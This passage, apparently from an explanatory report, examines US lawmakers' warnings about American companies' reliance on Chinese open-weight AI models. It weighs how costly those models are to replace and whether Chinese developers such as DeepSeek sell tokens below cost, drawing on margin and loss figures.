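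The chairs compare the situation to Huawei's network equipment, which Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to replace. According to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), they warn that removing the models could also take years and cost taxpayers billions. The warning gets some support from DoorDash, which estimated that replacing one model built into a larger system could take six months. OpenRouter's rankings suggest that switching is easier for simpler uses, because developers there left M2.5 within weeks. How hard a model is to replace probably depends on how much a company has built around it.

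The chairs also argue that Chinese developers sustain heavy losses with state support to make other countries dependent on them. A UBS survey cited by Yicai Global found gross profit margins of mostly 20% to 40% among Chinese developers. According to Nolan's summary of a report in The Information, DeepSeek had a gross margin of 82.9% on its API but still lost 715 million yuan in the first seven months of 2026. Gross margin excludes costs such as research, so a company can make money on every token and still lose money overall. These figures make it less likely that DeepSeek was selling tokens below the cost of running its models, though state support could still have helped pay for developing them.
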